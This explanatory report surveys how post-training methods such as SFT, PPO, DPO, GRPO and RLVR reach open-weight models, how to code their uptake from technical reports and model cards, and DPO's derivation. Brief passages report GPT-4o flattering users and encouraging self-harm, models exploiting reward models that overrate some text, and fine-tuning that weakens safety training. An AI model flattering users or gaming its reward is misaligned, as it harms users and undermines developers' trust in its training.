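# Which academic alignment techniques reach released open-weight models

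## How open-weight models are trained and documented

Alignment techniques are methods for making a language model behave as its users and developers intend, which includes following instructions, staying truthful and declining dangerous requests. Researchers at universities and companies publish many of these techniques, but only some are used to train models that the public can download. Developers usually publish some account of how they trained a model, so we can at least partly determine which techniques they used.

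A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and code. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further. Finding out how it came to behave as it does is harder and depends mostly on what the developer documented.

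Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Each copy keeps what the developer trained into it, and lacks what the developer failed to train into it, until someone changes that copy.

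*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, the American, Chinese and European models had 2.04 billion cumulative downloads, six times the figure of a year before. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million. Download counts are a rough measure of use because automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. The report therefore also counted derivatives, which are new models that other people make by training an existing one further. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of the new derivatives in February 2026, so Alibaba's training decisions affect a large share of what others build.

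Some of those others are large businesses. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies, from startups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with the leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary of roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the committees found that Airbnb's customer-support assistant runs on customized Qwen models and handles about 80,000 interactions a day.

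The coding company Cursor built its flagship model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on a large body of mostly code, then trained it briefly on example answers to coding tasks, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

A company that adapts a downloaded model starts from the original developer's choices and may never look at most of them. However, Tse and colleagues point out that further training on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The committees' chairmen wrote that products like these carry "the original model's training and behavior" without disclosing where they came from, which is therefore too strong as a general rule.

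### The InstructGPT recipe on one prompt

Most of the vocabulary for those choices goes back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories.

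Their recipe has three steps. Two candidate answers to the following invented prompt illustrate what each step changes: "Why is the sea salty? Answer in two sentences for a ten-year-old."

- **Answer A:** "Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. Water leaves the sea by turning into vapor, but the salt stays behind."
- **Answer B:** a long, accurate paragraph about sodium chloride, hydrothermal vents and salinity in parts per thousand.

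The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote good answers to prompts. Training on about 13,000 prompts then made the model more likely to produce those answers, word by word. After this step, the model answers the question, where GPT-3 might have replied with more questions. But the demonstrations don't show which of two acceptable-looking answers is better, so the model might, for example, write A 40% of the time and B 60%.

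In the second step the labelers compare. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. (Nine answers give 36 pairs, which is a lot of data for one sitting.) From these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model: a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. For a labeler who preferred A, the quantity that training pushes down is

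loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the function that turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores A and B equally, it gives A a 50% chance of being the preferred answer, and the loss is 0.69. If it has learned to score A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The scores are made up, but 73% is about how often two of OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. The assistant itself has not changed at all during this step. It still writes B more often than A.

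The third step changes that, with a reinforcement learning algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes its own answers to about 31,000 fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch: a reward model is only an imitation of the labelers, and a model that chases its score hard enough will find text that it overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Leaving out one refinement, an answer y earns

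r(y) − β log(p_new(y) / p_SFT(y))

where p_new and p_SFT are the probabilities of that answer under the model in training and under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that A and B were the only possible answers and β were 1. The model would then do best in training by writing A 64% of the time. At that point, the penalty lowers A's score from 1.2 to 0.72, while B's score rises from 0.2 to 0.72 because B has become rarer, so shifting further would gain nothing. With β at 0.5, A's share rises to 83%. How much the labelers' preferences influence the finished model therefore depends on β, which the developer chooses.

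Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Post-training is no longer cheap. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert guessed that Meta spent $10–20 million on it for Llama 2 in 2023 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 a year later, with staff and data accounting for most of the cost. These are an outsider's estimates, but they give a rough idea of how much a company saves by starting from downloaded weights.

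### The vocabulary of post-training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of mostly web text, and it picks up most of its knowledge at this stage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything that follows "post-training". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization trains it on judgments that one answer is better than another, using a reward model or, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), without one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token.

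These categories overlap. The second and third steps of InstructGPT, for example, count as both preference optimization and reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts methods by the source of the text that the model trains on. In off-policy learning, the text comes from a labeler, a teacher model or an old dataset. In on-policy learning, the model generates new text during training and learns from that. The difference matters in practice because a model trained only on good answers from other sources isn't trained to recover when it starts an answer badly.

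Developers have since changed the recipe several times, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). Meta replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3. In January 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to its R1 model. In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Nearly all of these recipes include SFT, but most omit PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

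### Shaping values and raising capability

While training InstructGPT, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, so the model usually followed harmful instructions too. When it was told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the same technique could teach a model to refuse harmful instructions.

The question about the sea could instead be "How do I open my neighbor's front door without a key?", with one answer that explains lock-picking and another that declines and suggests calling the neighbor. If the labelers prefer the second answer, the reward model learns to score it higher and PPO makes it more likely. If they prefer the first, training makes that answer more likely instead. The algorithm and its two formulas are the same whether the labelers favor politeness, ethical behavior or help with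 burglary.

The useful distinction is what a developer uses a method for. Some training shapes values and refusals, using scores or examples that reflect judgments about harm, honesty or tone. Other training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mainly improves capability. In RLVR, a program checks whether the model's answer to a math problem is right or whether its code passes tests, and the model gets better at math or code.

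*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first aimed to improve the model's reasoning, and the second aimed to make it more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), both stages used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rates each answer against other answers to the same prompt. It also describes how answers were scored. In the first stage, fixed rules checked accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. In the second, DeepSeek kept rules for the reasoning tasks and added reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and safety. Meta had taken a similar approach with Llama 2 in 2023, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in the same training process.

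A safety researcher learns little from the fact that DeepSeek used GRPO. An account of the techniques developers use has to record the algorithm and its purpose separately, and some cases will stay ambiguous. For example, when a model follows a request to explain something to a ten-year-old in two sentences, that could count as either respect for the user's wishes or skill. Zhao and colleagues observe that the research literature often treats alignment and reasoning methods as separate subjects, which makes it easier to miss how many techniques they share.

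### Reports, model cards and frameworks

Nobody can reliably infer a model's training recipe from its weights, so the evidence is mostly documentary and comes in three kinds.

A technical report is the developer's own paper on how it built and tested a model. A good one lists the training stages in order, the algorithm used in each and what the reward measured. This is the most direct evidence available that a method was used to train a particular set of weights. Lambert and Timbers could lay out the stages of more than a dozen recipes largely because such reports exist. But developers decide what to include, so when Lambert and Timbers recorded that they found no mention of distillation from several teachers for Kimi K2.5, that did not establish that the method wasn't used.

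A model card is a shorter document published alongside the weights, usually on Hugging Face. It typically covers the model's intended use, test scores and license terms, and sometimes includes a few lines on training. Some models have little other documentation. Lambert and Timbers, for example, had to rely on the card for DeepSeek's V3.1 because the company published no full report. Casper and colleagues read both kinds of document for ten widely downloaded language models, looking for safeguards, and they warn that "no mention" of a technique does not mean that the developer left it out. They also found that OpenAI had put its tests of harmful fine-tuning on gpt-oss in a separate paper, so a search of the main report alone can miss relevant tests.

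According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot base model only after an independent developer identified it. A company's failure to mention a training stage is therefore weak evidence that it skipped that stage.

The third kind of evidence is frameworks, which are software libraries that implement post-training methods, such as veRL and Hugging Face's TRL. Their code shows exactly what a method computes, often more precisely than the paper that proposed it. It also shows that somebody thought the method worth implementing and maintaining, but not that anyone used it on a model they released. Large developers often train with private code. The Allen Institute for AI is unusual in publishing both its Tülu and Olmo models and its post-training code, Open Instruct.

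These materials make it possible to examine which published methods trained the downloadable weights of 18 prominent models released between 2023 and 2026, and why developers chose those methods over others. Ouyang and colleagues offered an early guess about what influences that choice. Their first version of InstructGPT did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on standard language tests, a drop they called an "alignment tax". They wanted to reduce it partly because, they wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They recovered much of the lost performance by mixing some of the original pretraining into the PPO stage.

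## How to define uptake and record it from reports and model cards

Uptake is the use of a published technique in a released model. Measuring it means filling in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each technique, from the developers' reports and model cards. Reading these documents takes the most time, but earlier decisions about which techniques and models to include and what counts as use can affect the result just as much.

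### The techniques and where they came from

Coders have to compile the list of techniques from the research literature before they read the technical reports. A list compiled from the reports would include only techniques that somebody used, so it would overstate uptake. For the same reason, a technique keeps its column even if every cell in it is empty.

For alignment, the columns cover preference learning (DPO and variants such as IPO, KTO and SimPO), reinforcement learning and distillation, training to refuse requests or follow written rules, and safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights. How finely to divide these is a judgment call because researchers constantly rename and adjust methods. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) names five new training objectives for reasoning models that appeared within about a year. Giving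 each its own column would leave most of the grid blank, but combining them all would hide which ones developers chose. Recording both the family and the specific method is a workable compromise. The coder fills in both if a developer writes "DPO", but only the family if the developer just writes "preference optimization".

Each technique also gets an origin code of university-led, mixed or company-led, based on where the introducing paper's lead authors did the work. An internship counts as work at the company. "Mixed" covers shared leadership, including nonprofit institutes that work with universities.

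DPO is easy to classify as university-led because the 2023 paper's six authors were all at Stanford. The code records only who led the paper, so it doesn't show that DPO starts from the same objective OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

GRPO is harder to classify. It comes from DeepSeek's 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, and three of the paper's four core contributors were Tsinghua or Peking University students interning at DeepSeek. Counting affiliations would make GRPO mixed, but under the internship rule it is company-led. That seems right for a method that a company developed while training its own model, though a reader who cares about where researchers were educated could reasonably prefer "mixed".

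RLVR is hard to date because researchers were already rewarding code-writing models for passing tests before the Tülu 3 paper introduced the name in 2024. The coder uses the Tülu 3 paper as the source and notes the precursors separately. The paper came from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, so the coder records the origin as mixed. Any claim that RLVR "came from" one kind of institution should include the note about precursors.

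### Choosing the models

The panel consists of 18 models, six from each period:

| Period | Models |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2, Tülu 3, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 |
| 2026 | MiMo Flash V2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling |

The models are a purposive sample, chosen for specific reasons rather than at random. They are prominent, they span the period in which post-training changed most, and they include successive generations from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, the Allen Institute and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Successive generations are needed to tell whether a developer kept a technique or tried it only once. Because the sample isn't random, a share such as "9 of 18" describes only this panel, and it can't be used to calculate an estimate with a margin of error for open-weight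 models in general.

A random sample from Hugging Face would be worse, since most of it would be small adaptations of other people's models. Sampling by downloads looks more promising. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They then studied the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks more closely. Because many models stayed near the top for months, this gave only 2,875 distinct models, which accounted for almost half of all downloads.

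Most of that sample has nothing to do with alignment. In 2025, text generation models made up about 20% of its downloads, image generation models 23%, and models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search another 23%. Automated downloads also keep old models such as Meta's small OPT-125M in the counts, although hardly anyone uses them. Longpre and colleagues therefore preferred a measure that counts a download only if it falls within a year of the model's creation.

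Even with that correction, downloads often point to the wrong organization. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than 22% of downloads went to three groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) that mostly convert other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. If someone downloads a compressed copy of Llama from one of these groups, Meta still made the relevant training decisions. Longpre and colleagues adjusted for this in some of their analyses by crediting each adapted model's downloads to the model it started from.

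Sampling by derived models goes further, giving a model more weight the more people build on it. The advantage is that it follows a developer's choices into later models. But since most new derivatives start from Qwen, a derivative-weighted survey would largely measure what Alibaba does. Records of which models derive from which are also poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is optional and unverified, and that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent.

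The panel comes close to sampling by developer, which treats each release as one decision by one organization. Phi-4 counts as much as Qwen3, although far more people build on Qwen. This design suits a question about which techniques developers choose, but not an estimate of how many users talk to a DPO-trained model. For that estimate, the same grid could be weighted by downloads, with downloads of derived models credited to their base models.

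### Four levels of uptake

"Developers adopted DPO" could mean that they read the paper or that they trained their main product with DPO. The coder therefore records four levels of uptake separately.

| Level | Coding rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The model's documents name the technique's paper. | Meta cites PPO in its Llama 3 report, to explain why it preferred DPO. |
| Available | A maintained public framework implements the technique when the model comes out. | Hugging Face's TRL library offered DPO before Meta released Llama 3. |
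| Used | The documents state that the technique trained the released weights. | Meta reports training Llama 3 with DPO. |
| Retained | The same developer uses the technique again in its next generation. | Meta used SFT for Llama 2 and again for Llama 3. PPO fails this test. |

These levels don't form a ladder that every technique climbs in order. A company can train with its own method before any public library implements it, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. Availability is also a fact about a technique and a date, so it says little about any one model. (Framework download counts have a similar weakness, since people download a library for many reasons.)

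A technique counts as "used" only if the developer applied it to produce the released weights. Technical reports often describe methods that the developer tried only on a small model or in a comparison it then abandoned, and these don't count. If a developer releases several sizes and trains them differently, the coder needs one row per recipe or a fixed rule for choosing the main model. For every cell marked "used", the coder copies the supporting sentence and records the document's version and date, because developers revise reports and edit model cards after release. The entry should also state what the technique was used for, such as math or refusals.

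Nobody can code "retained" for a model without a successor, and most models in the 2026 panel don't have one. Counting these unfinished cells as failures would make recent techniques look short-lived. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for events that may not have happened yet, handles this kind of data.

### How much the documents leave out

At the "used" level, a cell can be "yes", "no" or "not stated". A "no" also requires evidence, either a statement from the developer that it did not use the technique or a description of the relevant training stage that is complete enough to rule it out. Everything else is "not stated", for the reason Casper and colleagues gave in their audit of safeguards in ten models.

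That category matters because most documents are not thorough. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% pointed to a policy on acceptable use. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related keywords in a card.

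The 75.2% figure probably overstates how much safety content the cards contain. The researchers searched for it with broad keyword lists based on a US government risk framework. "Capabilities" counts as a keyword for information security, and any word beginning with "capabilit" counts toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities would match both. These are the two most common categories in the results, with 288 and 256 models. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers that don't say what the developer tested. The figure also doesn't measure whether a card describes alignment training, which is a stricter requirement.

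*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 66,909 models on Hugging Face, found that the cards of the most-downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%, and also linked to more papers. This is compatible with the earlier finding on popularity. The top 500 models are all popular, so they may differ too little in popularity for it to matter much, and a longer card doesn't necessarily contain more about risk. For the panel, this means a prominent model is likely to have some documentation, but not necessarily the part that matters.

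A model's developer is a stronger predictor of what its card contains. Chae and colleagues found that cards cluster by developer, with Meta's and Google's containing more safety terms than Qwen's. So if two models in the panel come from the same company and neither's documentation mentions a technique, the omissions may reflect a single disclosure policy and should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

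Models across the whole site are documented much less thoroughly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected metadata on 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card. The median card was 238 words long, which leaves little room to describe training. Derived models tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) searched the configuration files, tags and names of 317,133 language models for signs of how each was made from its parent. It identified a method for 47.3% of them and a license for only 40.8%.

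Ajibode and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the missing information from settings in the configuration files needed to load each model. This increased the number of traceable chains of adaptation from 31,795 to 131,788. However, the classifiers can't supply missing entries in a grid of alignment techniques, because they predict broad categories such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Their keyword list groups "rlhf", "dpo" and "sft" under "finetune".

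Disclosure also changes over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although developers of open models scored above the mean. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. If developers write less about training, the number of models reported to use a given technique will tend to fall even if nobody stops using it.

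### Putting bounds on the missing answers

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers report using DPO for 9 of the 18 models, report another method in its place for 3, and report neither for 6. The share that used DPO could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, because any of those 6 models may have used it.

The lowest possible answer treats every silent model as a non-user: 9/18, or 50%. The highest treats every silent model as a user: (9 + 6)/18, or 83%. Economists call these worst-case bounds. Leaving out the silent models gives 9/12, or 75%, which is the figure that most summaries would print. It is correct for the panel only if the silent developers used DPO as often as the others did. More generally, if a fraction p of the silent models used it, the share is

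(9 + 6p) / 18

With p at 0.25 the share is 58%, and with p at 0.5 it is 67%. A developer that used a famous method has little reason to hide it, which suggests a low p. But p could be high if DPO has become so ordinary that developers don't mention it, or if they keep their whole recipe secret. The documents don't contain enough information to determine p, so the range should appear next to the 75%.

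The range from 50% to 83% is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't allow for sampling error because the panel is the whole group it describes. The range also depends on the three "no" answers being correct. If those developers described one preference stage but left out others, they could have used DPO as well, and the upper bound would rise to 100%. The rule for coding "no" therefore has to be strict.

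Bounds are most useful for comparing periods. Say that of six early models, 4 report DPO, 1 reports another method and 1 is silent. Of six later models, 2 report it, 1 reports another method and 3 are silent. The count of reported users has halved. The bounds, though, are 67% to 83% for the early group and 33% to 83% for the later one, so the evidence is consistent with a large decline or with none. (These numbers are also invented.)

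### Where coding goes wrong

Vague names are the most common problem. A developer may write that it "applied reinforcement learning" or "aligned the model with human preferences", and either phrase covers many methods. Longpre and colleagues hired trained annotators and told them to consult papers and code repositories as well as model cards, but their coding guide had only one label for reinforcement learning from feedback. That was enough for a survey of all of Hugging Face, but it would not distinguish PPO from GRPO. The guide's separate "Undisclosed" and "Unsure" options are worth copying because they distinguish a developer's silence from an annotator's confusion.

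Forcing each model into one category loses information too. When Ajibode and colleagues had only a model's name to go on, they classified it by the last method mentioned in the name. That rule would classify a compressed copy of one of DeepSeek's distilled models, with "Distill" in the middle of its name and "4bit" at the end, as quantization. The category would omit the distillation, which probably affected the model's behavior much more. The panel's grid avoids this by recording every technique that a model's documents report.

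Method names can also hide both similarities and differences. Nikolich and colleagues trained one small Qwen model with several methods on the same math solutions and compared the weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. SFT and two variants, RFT (which drops wrong answers) and RIFT (which weights answers by reward), changed the weights in almost the same direction, with similarities of about 0.97. DFT, which multiplies the SFT loss by a single extra factor, had a similarity to SFT of only 0.57. Of two methods with GRPO in their names, the one that learned from a fixed set of answers had a similarity to SFT of about 0.74, while the one that generated fresh answers during training had a similarity of 0.025. When a report gives a formula, the coder should therefore compare it with the formula in the original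 paper and treat the name as a hint. Developers also describe methods without using their usual names. For example, a reward based on fixed rules that check math answers is RLVR even if the report doesn't use that term.

Automated tools make it easy to mistake citation for use. Hugging Face stores the papers linked to a model as tags, and a script can quickly collect thousands of them. But a tag may point to the model's own report, a dataset, a test or a method that the developer compared with its own, so a tag alone is only enough to record a paper as "cited".

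Synthetic data can make it harder to see which technique produced a model's behavior. A developer might use only SFT, on answers written by another company's model. If that other model learned to refuse dangerous requests through preference training, the new model may pick up its refusals, and even its phrasing, without any preference training of its own. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage" and note that developers rarely disclose it in a standard way. The coder should mark SFT as used, code preference optimization only from the developer's own documents, and record the teacher model in a separate field. The same field works for models such as Cursor's Composer 2, which started from weights that Moonshot had already trained.

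Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. It has yes-or-no boxes for SFT, preference training and feedback from humans or AI, and fields for naming any model that supplied training data. If a developer ticked "no", readers would know that a method was reported as not used, rather than just not mentioned. The template has no box for RLVR, which is a large part of current post-training, and developers would have to fill it in honestly.

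Even with good rules, two people will read some passages differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, dealt with this in a study of 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face. Two annotators worked through early batches together to settle the categories, then labeled the remaining threads independently, and a third researcher helped to resolve disagreements. Before that discussion their agreement on topics was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

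κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented DPO example, suppose both coders record 9 "yes", 3 "no" and 6 "not stated" but disagree about two of the 18 models. They agree on 89% of the models, while coders who assigned the same totals at random would agree on 39%, which gives a kappa of 0.82. That looks respectable, but with only 18 models each disputed "yes" moves the lower bound by almost six percentage points, so it makes sense to publish the disputed cells along with the score.

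### What the weights themselves can confirm

Checking the documents against the weights works fairly well for lineage. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that assumes two models came from separate training runs. It simulates many copies of the weights that would be equally likely under that assumption, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than chance would explain. The researchers used their methods to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

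Other methods look for a fingerprint in each model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured the overall size of the numbers in each layer's weight matrices and correlated the resulting profiles across more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs that share a base model scored highest, followed by models of different sizes from one series, then unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool for such checks reads only about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download might be 15 gigabytes, and it can return no verdict when the evidence is weak.

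Ancestry in this sense covers only copied weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants from unrelated models in tests on small networks and GPT-2. It correctly classed distilled models as unrelated, because a student can learn a teacher's behavior without inheriting its weights. The score therefore can't show that one model was distilled from another. Methods that compare outputs might. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes one method that builds a family tree from similarities in the models' text, and another that tests whether two models predict the same next tokens. The second can suggest that two models are related but not which one came first.

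Confirming a method is much harder than confirming a parent. In the experiment by Nikolich and colleagues, DPO changed the weights in a distinctive direction, with a similarity of only about 0.06 to SFT's change. But two runs of the same method from different random starting points had a similarity as low as 0.07. A tenfold change in learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also shifted the direction considerably. So an unusual direction could mean DPO, or SFT with other settings. Nikolich and colleagues also knew exactly what the model looked like before training and changed only a small set of added parameters, advantages that an outsider with a finished model lacks.

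Weights can still reveal something about what a model learned. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that training models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests leaves a measurable trace, and that a stronger trace correlates with more successful attacks. The experiments covered only SFT under controlled conditions. They did not test reinforcement learning or the multi-stage training that developers use to build most current models.

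Developers could make such checks easier by releasing the weights from each training stage. The Allen Institute did this for Tülu 3, publishing the SFT and DPO checkpoints along with the final model, so outsiders can at least measure what each stage changed.

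## Direct preference optimization and its variants in released models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al.) introduced it in May 2023. By the end of 2024, Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI had reported using it on open-weight models. Researchers also proposed many variants, many of which change the formula. These developers mostly kept the original formula with small fixes and focused their effort on the answer pairs.

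### From the reward-model objective to the DPO loss

In the third step of the InstructGPT recipe, PPO adjusts the model to raise the average of r(y) − β log(p_new(y) / p_SFT(y)) over its answers y. This requires a reward model to compute r(y) and a steady supply of new answers for it to score. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both by starting from a result others had already derived, a simple formula for the model that maximizes this average.

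p_best(y) = p_SFT(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert gives the proof step by step in his textbook. In outline, a model's average falls short of the maximum by β times the KL divergence between that model and p_best. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are identical, so no other model can do as well as p_best.

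In the invented example about the salty sea, the SFT model wrote answer A 40% of the time and answer B 60%, their rewards were 1.2 and 0.2, and β was 1. To apply the formula, we multiply 0.4 by e^1.2 to get 1.328, and 0.6 by e^0.2 to get 0.733. Their sum, 2.061, is Z. Dividing 1.328 by Z shows that the best model writes A 64% of the time, the same figure as before.

With only two possible answers, Z is easy to compute. A real model can write an astronomical number of them, and nobody can add them all up. Rafailov and colleagues therefore rearranged the formula to give the reward:

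r(y) = β log(p_best(y) / p_SFT(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The reward model's loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. (In the example, the two logarithms are 0.48 for A and −0.52 for B. They differ by 1.0, and so do the rewards.) The last step puts the model in training in place of p_best:

loss = −log σ(β log(p_new(A) / p_SFT(A)) − β log(p_new(B) / p_SFT(B)))

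Here A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one. Each log-ratio is positive if the model has become more likely to write that answer since SFT and negative if it has become less likely. Multiplied by β, the log-ratio serves as the reward. The gap between the two rewards is the margin, and σ converts it into the probability that a labeler prefers A. The SFT model stays fixed as the reference model. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the reference to reach a given margin.

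If A's log-ratio is +2 and B's is −3 partway through training, the model has become about seven times more likely to write A and 20 times less likely to write B. The sevenfold increase is possible because any one complete answer from a real model starts out very improbable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. This gives a 62% chance that A is preferred and a loss of 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

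Each training step makes A more likely and B less likely, with a larger weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The weight on this pair is 0.38, and it would be 0.62 if the log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, where it did at least as well as PPO-based training. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so the paper alone was limited evidence that DPO would work for developers of larger models.

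The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give the same 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though the model is now less likely to write the answer that people preferred. Lambert treats this as one of DPO's core problems because, in practice, the probability of both answers often falls, and that of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Another limitation is that the pairs usually come from other models or earlier versions, so they may not contain the current model's mistakes.

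### What the variants change

The table below defines five variants that come up often. In it, d(y) is an answer's log-ratio, n(y) is its length in tokens, and m(y) is its average log-probability per token under the model being trained.

| Method | Loss | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(d(A) − d(B))) | |
| Length-normalized DPO | −log σ(β(d(A)/n(A) − d(B)/n(B))) | Divides each log-ratio by length |
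| SimPO | −log σ(β(m(A) − m(B)) − γ) | Drops the reference model and adds a target margin, γ |
| IPO | (d(A) − d(B) − 1/(2β))² | Aims for a fixed gap |
| ORPO | −m(A) − λ log σ(log odds(A) − log odds(B)) | Combines SFT and preference training |
| KTO | 1 − σ(β(d(y) − z)) for a good answer, 1 − σ(β(z − d(y))) for a bad one | Needs no pairs |

Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its token count, because a long answer can build up a large log-ratio just by having many tokens. If A has 30 tokens and B has 150, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 become 0.067 and −0.02 per token. These values are so small that β has to be much larger. At β = 5, the margin is 0.43 and the loss is 0.50, while at β = 0.1 the margin would be under 0.01. A report that uses length-normalized DPO with a β of 5 can therefore describe training of similar strength to one that uses standard DPO with a β of 0.1.

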